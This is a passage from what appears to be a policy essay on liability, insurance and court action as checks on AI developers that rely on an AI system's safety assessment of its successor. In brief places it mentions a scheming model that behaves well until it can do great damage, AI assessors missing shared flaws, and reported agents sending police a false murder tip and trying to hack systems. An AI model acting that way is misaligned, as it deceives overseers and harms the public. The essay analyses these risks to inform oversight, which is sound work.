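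Suppose a company is determined to release its model because a delay would cost $10 million. Without an AI assessment, courts would find fault 45% of the time, and the company's expected penalty would be $1.8 million. With one, it would be $1.2 million after an approval or $3.2 million after a warning. Asking for an assessment therefore raises the expected penalty if the company thinks a warning is more than 30% likely. The brain bleed figures give a similar threshold, about 28%. It is also possible, given those figures, that an approval by itself gives no protection, in which case asking can only raise the expected penalty.

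The companies with the most reason to suspect a problem are therefore the least likely to ask. But if delay costs $2 million, a company willing to hold its model gains from asking unless it thinks a warning is more than 75% likely.

Courts could fix this by treating a company that made no serious assessment at least as harshly as one that ignored a warning. If they found fault 80% of the time in both cases, not asking would cost $3.2 million, and asking could never cost more. The rule would also need to cover what a company asks its assessor, because it could ask about minor risks and leave out the one that worries its engineers. The rule should also accept a good human assessment in place of an AI one, or companies would have a new reason to rely on AI.

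## Using insurers to check reliance on AI assessments

Even a developer that would rather not ask for a safety assessment may need one to get liability insurance, which pays people the company harms, up to a limit. An insurer that charges too little to cover a dangerous model loses money, so it has good reason to find out why the developer thinks the model is safe.

### How an insurer can influence a release

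*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions to help insurers decide which companies that use AI agents to cover, and on what terms. Examples include how often people override the agents and whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain the main safeguards. An insurer of the Model N developer should also ask how many planted flaws Model N had missed and who outside the company had checked its assessment. Requiring written answers might help by itself, because the executive would have to find the answers.

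Good answers could lower the premium. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. The insurer could exclude from the policy any harm from a model that only an AI system had assessed. It could also require a human review as a condition of cover and send inspectors to check whether it took place.

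An insurer could also refuse to insure the developer. That would hurt even a developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses.

Insurers sometimes enforce their conditions. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

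That outcome is fine if only the policyholder suffers. But if Model N's developer lied about a human review, canceling its policy would mostly punish the accident's victims. In similar car insurance cases, British law usually makes the insurer pay the injured person first and then lets it pursue the driver. A law on AI insurance should probably do the same.

### Why a discount won't buy the review

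Suppose the Model N developer buys $1 billion of cover and bears the other $4 billion of any accident itself. The expected claim is the chance of an accident multiplied by $1 billion:

| Chance of an accident without the review | Expected claim without the review | Expected claim with the review | Fair discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Model N's estimate) | $1 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
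| 2% (true risk) | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |

The review costs $20 million and prevents $60 million of expected harm, but most of that harm falls outside the policy. Even an insurer that somehow knew the true risk could therefore offer a discount of only $12 million for it. An executive who believed Model N would expect the review to save the company another $2.4 million on the uninsured $4 billion, bringing the total to $14.4 million, still less than the review costs.

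Premiums also include a profit margin. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula that divides the expected loss, with various adjustments, by one minus the margin. Under that formula, the discount would reach $20 million only if the insurer's margin were 40%. If cover were raised to about $1.5 billion, the discount and the executive's own expected saving would together just pay for the review.

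The premium might still change the executive's mind, because a quote of $20 million shows that an insurer with $1 billion at stake thinks the risk is 20 times what Model N estimated. If the executive agreed, the review would look like a bargain, since it would save the company $48 million on the uninsured part alone.

Otherwise, the insurer would have to require the review, and competition makes this difficult. An insurer that requires the review can charge $8 million, but with the cost of the review the developer pays $28 million in total. A rival that charges $20 million and requires nothing is cheaper. A rival that believes Model N and charges $1 million is cheaper still. If that rival insured one such release a year, it would have a 90% chance of going five years without a claim, and it would then seem to judge risk better than its competitors.

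Insurers are more likely to insist on cheap checks. The outside review in the earlier example cost $500,000 and had a 10% chance of preventing the accident, so it would reduce the expected claim by $2 million at the true risk. An insurer could pay for that review itself and still save $1.5 million on average.

### The market in late 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent coverage", older kinds of policy that never mention AI but may cover it. The customer pays nothing extra for the AI risk, and the insurer may not have considered it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

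*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could leave claims in dispute. A similar dispute over a cyberattack took years to resolve. Merck, a drug company, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance after the NotPetya attack of 2017, but some insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. New Jersey courts disagreed, and the case settled only in 2024. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, which gives insurers a reason to write clearer exclusions.

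Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own versions. According to Trout and colleagues, state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats this withdrawal as an economic problem. It is also an accountability problem, because an insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask how the developer checked its model.

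Specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to $50 million, which would pay for 1% of the Model N accident. Some of these insurers want customers to meet a standard first. American property insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. One such standard for AI, AIUC-1, requires AI agents to pass outside tests every quarter, while the better-known ISO 42001 requires testing but sets no pass mark. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Cristian Trout, lead author of both works cited here. It is for businesses that build or use agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a certificate under it would be little evidence of how Model N's developer makes release decisions.

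Leading developers have not been able to buy nearly enough cover for a disaster. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

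Anthropic warned in the version of its stock offering registration statement filed on October 26, 2026, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The amended version of November 10, which the Platkin LLP complaint quotes, kept the warning about the whole industry.

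Such warnings help protect a company from investors' lawsuits, so this one doesn't prove that insurers had studied the risk and refused to cover it. But it fits what is known about their capacity. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and most have far less, so insurers could pay for a $5 billion accident if they wanted to. If a developer can't buy that much cover, the more likely reason is that insurers don't trust anyone's estimate of the risk.

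### What nuclear insurers did

American insurers have covered a rare and potentially enormous risk before. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today, the operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of cover, which comes from a pool of companies called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which raises the total to around $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for the rest. After a serious release of radiation, operators lose most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove fault.

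The pool's engineers inspect the plants, and the pool adds surcharges for plants they rate poorly. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. This suggests that the engineers can judge how safe a plant is. It doesn't show that they made the plants safer, because the regulator and the industry's own safety body were also inspecting them.

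The insurers also seem to have resisted an overconfident official assessment. In 1975, a study for the government put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at one in 20,000 per year of operation. A 1981 study worked backward from premiums and found that insurers were charging as if the chance were about one in 400, 50 times higher. In 1992, an analysis of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may not have believed the chance was that high. But they had money at stake and did not simply accept the official number. Someone should have treated Model N's 0.1% the same way.

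When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the insurers began paying evacuated families within days and eventually paid about $71 million. A much worse accident would quickly exhaust the fund. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the harm.

A similar scheme for AI would be harder to run. Reactors change slowly, and engineers broadly agree on what to inspect. AI developers release new models every few months, and experts still disagree about which tests matter. The financial structure would be easier to copy. If ten developers each owed up to $500 million after an accident at any one of them, together they could pay for the whole Model N accident, and each would have a reason to ask how the others assess their models.

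Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for AI developers to share liability. They might do this by setting up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. The members would know far more about AI than an ordinary insurer does, but they would also be rivals, with reasons to obstruct one another's releases or to agree on lenient rules for everyone. If they all relied on AI assessors, they might see nothing strange in Model N assessing its own successor.

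### Whether insurers make good regulators

In a 2012 article, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often do the work of regulators and courts by estimating risks, deciding which precautions are worth taking and investigating accidents. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers fund independent crash-safety ratings and want those ratings to be accurate because insurers pay the claims. The private bodies that would check developers under laws like California's have no such stake. The article proposes creating such a stake by requiring developers to buy liability insurance.

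Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this happens less often than its supporters think. They collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate or encouraged box-ticking. Some insurers helped policyholders avoid liability by hiding information. Insurers want to reduce the claims they pay, and improving safety is only one way to do that.

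Insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else will pay. Suppose the Model N executive knows the true risk but the premium is the same with or without the review. With $1 billion of cover, the review still saves the company $48 million on its uninsured losses, so the executive buys it. With $4 billion of cover, the review saves only $12 million, so the executive skips it. The executive's decision changes at about $3.3 billion of cover. Cover above that level would compensate victims better but could cause the accident, unless the insurer required the review or reflected it in the premium.

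Cyber insurance gives some support to both sides. According to Trout, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of the premiums they collected that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes largely to the pandemic, and later fell. Insurers also began to require multi-factor authentication, a cheap precaution that they can check fairly easily. So they seem able to price risk across the market as a whole and to spread a few basic protections.

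Insurers have been much worse at telling one company's risk from another's. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, argue that cyber insurers set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry, and would struggle even more to judge individual AI developers. Trout accepts much of this but replies that a crude premium can still discourage a company from releasing too much too fast. It can, but a premium based on revenue gives the Model N executive no reason to order a review.

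Cyber insurance has also had a worrying effect on evidence. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in interviews that insurers often send hacked companies to a lawyer first, and that lawyers sometimes tell investigators not to write a report in case a court orders the company to disclose it. If AI insurers did the same, victims would lose some of the records they need, and other developers would learn less from the accident.

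Trout concludes that insurers can improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and harm outsiders, because customers won't punish a developer for risks to other people. He thinks insurers are unlikely to do this unless the law requires developers to buy cover. He would require leading developers to carry a large amount of cover for a few named catastrophes, and would bar them from meeting that requirement with a captive, an insurer the developer owns, because no outsider would then be checking anything. His employer would probably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. The argument fits the Model N figures, in which a voluntary buyer chooses the least demanding insurer.

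### Scarce data and simultaneous losses

Insurers normally set premiums using past claims, but AI has produced few relevant ones. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involved businesses that use AI. Insurers can't use records of fake videos and copyright disputes to estimate how often an AI assessor misses a serious flaw. Better data would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so they would base premiums partly on repeated tests of the customer's current system.

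Governments can help insurers estimate losses from events that have not happened. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the US Treasury publishes a fictional terrorist attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate what they would lose. The Treasury could also publish a scenario in which several developers rely on the same flawed AI assessor. The estimates would be rough, but insurers would at least learn how many of their policies the same mistake could affect.

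An insurer's possible losses depend heavily on how many developers could have accidents at once. Suppose it covers ten developers for $1 billion each, and each has a 2% chance per year of an accident that uses its full cover. The expected claims are $200 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is only 1.6%. But if all ten developers rely on similar assessors that miss the same flaw, the insurer could face a 2% chance of ten accidents at once. The expected claims would be the same, but the insurer would have to pay $10 billion if those accidents happened. That equals 50 years of premiums set to match expected claims.

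Businesses that buy AI have a similar problem, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of their deployments. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses caused by a defect in one of those models from ordinary policies and covering them separately. One option is a catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers toward tougher safety standards. Until separate coverage exists, the exclusions would leave the largest losses uninsured.

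### When the insurer's AI reads the developer's AI

Thorough underwriting takes a lot of skilled work, so Trout and colleagues suggest AI agents could help with it. An AI agent could read thousands of pages of an AI-written safety assessment and check that every claim had some evidence and that the numbers agreed. But it would be much less likely to question an assumption it shared with Model N.

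Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that Model N has missed a flaw like the one in its successor. The insurer's AI reader approves all sound assessments and catches 80% of unsound ones in tests where people planted the errors. If the reader approves Model N's assessment, the chance of a missed flaw falls to about 8%, and the insurer charges $2.5 million for $1 billion of cover. But if the reader catches only 20% of the errors that models like Model N make, the chance is still about 26% and the fair premium is about $5.9 million. The insurer has then charged less than half of what it should, and if it uses the same reader for all ten developers, it has probably undercharged every one of them.

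Insurers have an advantage over a single developer because they can spread the cost of checking. Ten developers in a pool could each pay $2 million a year toward one full human review. The pool would choose which member to review at random, after the pool's AI reader had given a verdict. In most years, the review would not cover Model N's successor. But the pool would gradually learn how often its AI reader was wrong, and no member could be sure that only an AI would read its next assessment.

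## Estimating whether accountability would deter premature reliance

Insurers and courts can make a developer more careful only if the executives who approve releases expect a bad release to hurt them. They have to expect that someone will trace an accident to the company, that a court will hold the company liable, and that the company will have to pay. They also have to care about this when they decide whether to approve a release, perhaps years before any judgment.

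The Model N case shows how easily this can fail. The table assumes strict liability and, except in the last row, an executive who knows the true risk is 2%.

| Developer's situation | Expected payment without the review | Expected payment with the review | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always held liable and can pay in full | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Can pay only $1 billion | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |
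| Can pay in full, but held liable only 30% of the time | $30 million | $12 million | $18 million |
| Both weaknesses | $6 million | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Always held liable and can pay in full, but believes Model N | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The review costs $20 million, so a developer that cares only about money buys it only in the first row. Either a low chance of liability or a limited ability to pay is enough to defeat deterrence. Such a developer would buy the review if it could pay in full and had at least a one-in-three chance of being held liable, or if it was certain to be held liable and had at least about $1.7 billion to lose. Tougher courts would do little to deter the executive in the last row, who doesn't expect an accident.

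The cause of a $5 billion accident may be easy to hide, even though the accident itself is not. Kahn reports that an Anthropic agent tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents while searching old logs. Medicine has a similar problem. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) used more than 30,000 New York hospital records to estimate that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

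In theory, courts can make up for missed cases by raising damages in the ones they see. If they hold the developer liable 30% of the time, multiplying damages by 3.3 restores the full $60 million saving. But the damages then come to almost $17 billion, which the developer has to be able to pay.

Delay weakens deterrence too. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment. An executive who expects to leave in two years might treat each dollar of the company's future losses as worth 30 cents, which weakens deterrence as much as if the company had only a 30% chance of being held liable.

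### Developers that can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when someone could cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since they lose everything either way. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful defendant owes nothing. A developer with $1.2 billion would skip the review under strict liability, where it saves $14.4 million in expected payments, but buy it under negligence, where it removes the whole expected payment of $24 million. This assumes that courts reliably recognize carelessness and that victims can prove causation, which are big assumptions for AI.

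Economists have disputed parts of this analysis. Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) shows that strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule when care costs money, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway. In the Model N case, this effect lowers the amount the developer must have at stake under strict liability by only about $13 million, because bankruptcy is unlikely.

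Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that inability to pay and escaping a lawsuit usually affect prevention differently. For example, suppose a limited release would cut an accident's damage from $5 billion to $2 billion without changing the 2% risk. A developer with only $1 billion would save nothing in liability, because either accident would bankrupt it. A developer that could pay in full, but that courts would hold liable only 30% of the time, would save an expected $18 million.

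Google or Meta could pay for a $5 billion accident, but many smaller developers couldn't. A rich company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

Shavell suggests making parent companies or shareholders liable, which works if they can control the risky decisions. Lawmakers could also require insurance or minimum assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such rules can keep out companies that ought to take part. After the review, the successor's expected harm is $40 million. A company with $1 billion in assets could cover that average harm, but a rule requiring $5 billion would exclude it.

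### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Some AI accidents could be too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. He proposes that when a smaller accident looks as though it could have been much worse, courts should charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

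Suppose that Model N's successor also had a one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $100 million. Because the smaller accident has a 2% chance, a court would have to add $5 billion in punitive damages after it ($100 million divided by 2%) for the developer to expect to pay that $100 million. If the review cuts both risks by 60%, it would then save the developer an expected $120 million instead of $60 million.

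The punitive awards can become very large. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a system that has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is about 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion. If the only warning were an accident that had a 2% chance, the punitive award would have to be about $4 trillion, which would bring back the problem of a defendant who can't pay. Weil's scheme works best when small accidents are fairly common, so that courts can spread the charge over many of them.

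Jurors would also have to estimate tiny probabilities on which experts disagree widely. If one expert says one in 100,000 and another says one in a million, the award would be $5 billion under the first estimate and $500 million under the second. Weil replies that only the developer's expectations matter, so random errors are tolerable as long as juries don't tend to err in one direction. But juries might well tend to overestimate, since they would have just heard about a real accident.

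Current American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so an executive who sincerely trusted Model N would probably not owe them. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. It has sometimes let punitive damages reflect harm that could have happened but didn't, as in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, but TXO had acted in bad faith. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but couldn't override the constitutional limits.

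The most troubling objection is that a developer could prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a model to avoid the minor misbehavior that leads to lawsuits without fixing a rarer, deadlier flaw. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. This is right in principle, but nobody knows how to measure that reduction.

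Some dangers may also give no warning. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his scheme fails for them. One example would be a scheming model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage, which is among the main things developers want AI assessors to detect.

### Experiments on accountability

These calculations assume that the developer carefully weighs expected gains and losses. Psychologists have tested whether accountability makes people less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking.

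In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes missed a problem or recommended the wrong action. The students could check the aid against reliable instruments. Some expected to have to justify their overall performance, others the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a target, and another group was not accountable for anything. Students accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to answer for, and an executive whose board asks mainly about launch dates may check a safety assessment no more than an executive whose board asks nothing.

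An earlier study of professionals is less encouraging. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Professionals probably already feel responsible for their work, so another reminder adds little.

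*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) found something similar with AI advice on hiring. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the final decision and others that the system could make errors. The warning led participants to check more of the underlying information, but the reminder of responsibility did not. This fits the last row of the table, where the executive would pay for a review but sees no need for one.

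Real stakes may deter premature reliance better than reminders do. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more and when checking was easier. But checking a safety assessment may take months, far longer than the minute it takes to check a maze.

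The timing and kind of accountability also matter. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves. It helps if they don't know what their audience wants to hear and if the audience cares about how they decided. People who learn afterward that they must explain a choice tend to defend it instead. A lawsuit comes after the decision and a bad outcome, so it may prompt less careful thought than a skeptical colleague's question before the decision.

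None of these participants was running a company with lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. The experiments are better evidence about how a reviewer or executive reads an AI's verdict than about how a company responds to the threat of damages.

### What malpractice law has done for patients

Doctors and hospitals have faced lawsuits long enough for researchers to look for effects on patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared health care under higher and lower liability risk. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

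In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the effect of a rule that stops active-duty members of the US military from suing over treatment at military hospitals. Hospital spending on patients who couldn't sue was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. So some of the extra care doctors give under the threat of lawsuits seems to be wasted.

Some evidence points the other way. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2006. Hospitals in those states gradually became less safe, relative to hospitals in other states, by standard measures of preventable complications. These measures may detect effects that death rates miss, because most errors don't kill anyone.

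Malpractice law is a weak test of how liability could affect an AI developer. Few negligently injured patients sue, and insurers usually pay without raising a doctor's premium by much. A frontier developer, by contrast, would probably be sued after a large, obvious accident and bear much of the loss itself. The medical evidence is still relevant because it suggests that exposure to lawsuits alone achieves little when the four conditions for deterrence are mostly missing.

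### How accountability can backfire

Fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its models and keeping records, but Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records usually help the developer. They cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers suggesting that nuclear operators can reduce their liability by documenting how they manage risk.

A Michigan hospital system tried something like this by telling patients about errors and offering compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that the system's rate of lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. The study covered only one hospital system and had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Openness also appeals most to a company that expects good results. A company that suspects Model N misses half of all serious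 flaws still has a reason not to measure its miss rate.

Companies can also push blame onto junior staff. By September 2016, Wells Fargo had fired about 5,300 employees over sales abuses that included opening accounts without customers' permission. Its chief executive left the next month, but a regulator didn't fine him $17.5 million and bar him from the banking industry until 2020. If an AI developer's executives expect a reviewer to be fired after an accident, the threat of punishment falls on someone who can't order the $20 million review.

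Weil warns that strict rules could drive AI development abroad, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. But foreign competition doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of care. Suppose the review delays the successor and a quarter of its users switch to a foreign model with the original 2% risk. If harm is proportional to use, total expected harm still falls from $100 million to $55 million.

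### A catastrophe that nobody could pay for

Liability deters a developer least when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer can lose. If a developer worth $200 billion runs the one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $2 million. A review that cut this risk by 60% would prevent $60 million of expected harm but save the developer only $1.2 million. If no courts were still working after the catastrophe, the review would save the developer nothing in damages.

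The executive might die too, which is a reason to be careful. But Weil points out that people feel the loss of their own lives more strongly than the loss of everyone else's, so the executive may still accept too much risk.

The law therefore has to act on the risky decision itself, as it does when it fines speeding drivers who haven't hit anyone. If inspectors catch half of all skipped reviews, the fine has to exceed $40 million before a $20 million review becomes the cheaper choice. Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is far too small. The power to stop a release would be a stronger threat, and Shavell notes that prison can deter people who have too little money for damages to matter.

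Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, partly because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). On the AXRP podcast, he argues that liability makes developers find the best precautions themselves, while regulators may not know what to require. That is an advantage for accidents a developer can pay for. For a catastrophe with no smaller accident beforehand, the limits of liability he describes are a reason to prefer regulation, even if the required checks are imperfect.

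### Suing before anyone is hurt

People can also ask a court to stop a dangerous activity before it causes a disaster. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously researching more capable AI.

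The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
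- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer could lose control of

A practice is unlawful under this statute if it breaks another law, and no statute bans building superintelligence. The plaintiffs therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety.

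The advocacy groups suing AI companies have to show that they themselves lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument could succeed, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

Proving the danger will be harder, because courts generally want plaintiffs to show that a future nuisance is probable. Platkin LLP's complaint describes AI agents getting into an Australian government healthcare database and trying to hack a university's digital library. These incidents support the claim that developers don't fully control their systems, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. The complaint also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk that AI goes "really,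 really badly" at about 25%. That figure is alarming, but it is below half and covers the whole industry, not one company's next model.

A judge might also decline to intervene. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court refused to use the same statute to settle a complicated question of health care policy. Freezing AI development at five companies would be a much larger intervention, would require the judge to determine which models were "more capable," and would leave foreign developers free to continue. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

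A narrower order, barring a developer from releasing a major model until someone independent had checked its safety assessment, would be easier to defend. In the Model N case, it would have required the review that was missing without asking a judge to decide how capable AI should become. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that the developer's own checks were inadequate, and before an accident that evidence is mostly in the developer's files.

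In September, as part of its lawsuit over ChatGPT's safety, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would wait for additional safeguards before resuming. The timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the pause.

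## Naming who answers before the decision is made

Courts seldom stop a release before anyone is hurt, so it is mostly up to developers and regulators to decide in advance who will answer for it. Britain's armed forces had to work out how to do this after losing a plane whose safety case was badly wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the plane that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died. The plane's safety case, finished the year before, had rated the fire risk from that pipe as tolerable.

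The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at three organizations.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified," and the hot pipe was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much it had left undone. QinetiQ, the defense technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team "outsourced its thinking," Haddon-Cave wrote. It accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, then classified the remaining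 hazards itself and misclassified the pipe.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the planes had helped write the safety case, and few there knew it existed. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the crash. Victims of an AI accident may struggle to get a similar finding on causation.

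The review blamed ten people by name, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. Three worked at BAE, three on the project team and two at QinetiQ, and the other two had run military logistics during years of cuts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that the ministry paid the widows £15 million and that military investigators thought they had enough evidence to charge an officer.

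An investigation that starts after an accident depends on people who have good reason to keep quiet. Owen reports in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Nimrod project team, faced no disciplinary action and answered "no comment" to every question. One victim's mother said investigators told her that BAE employees had sent identical letters declining to help.

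### Duty holders

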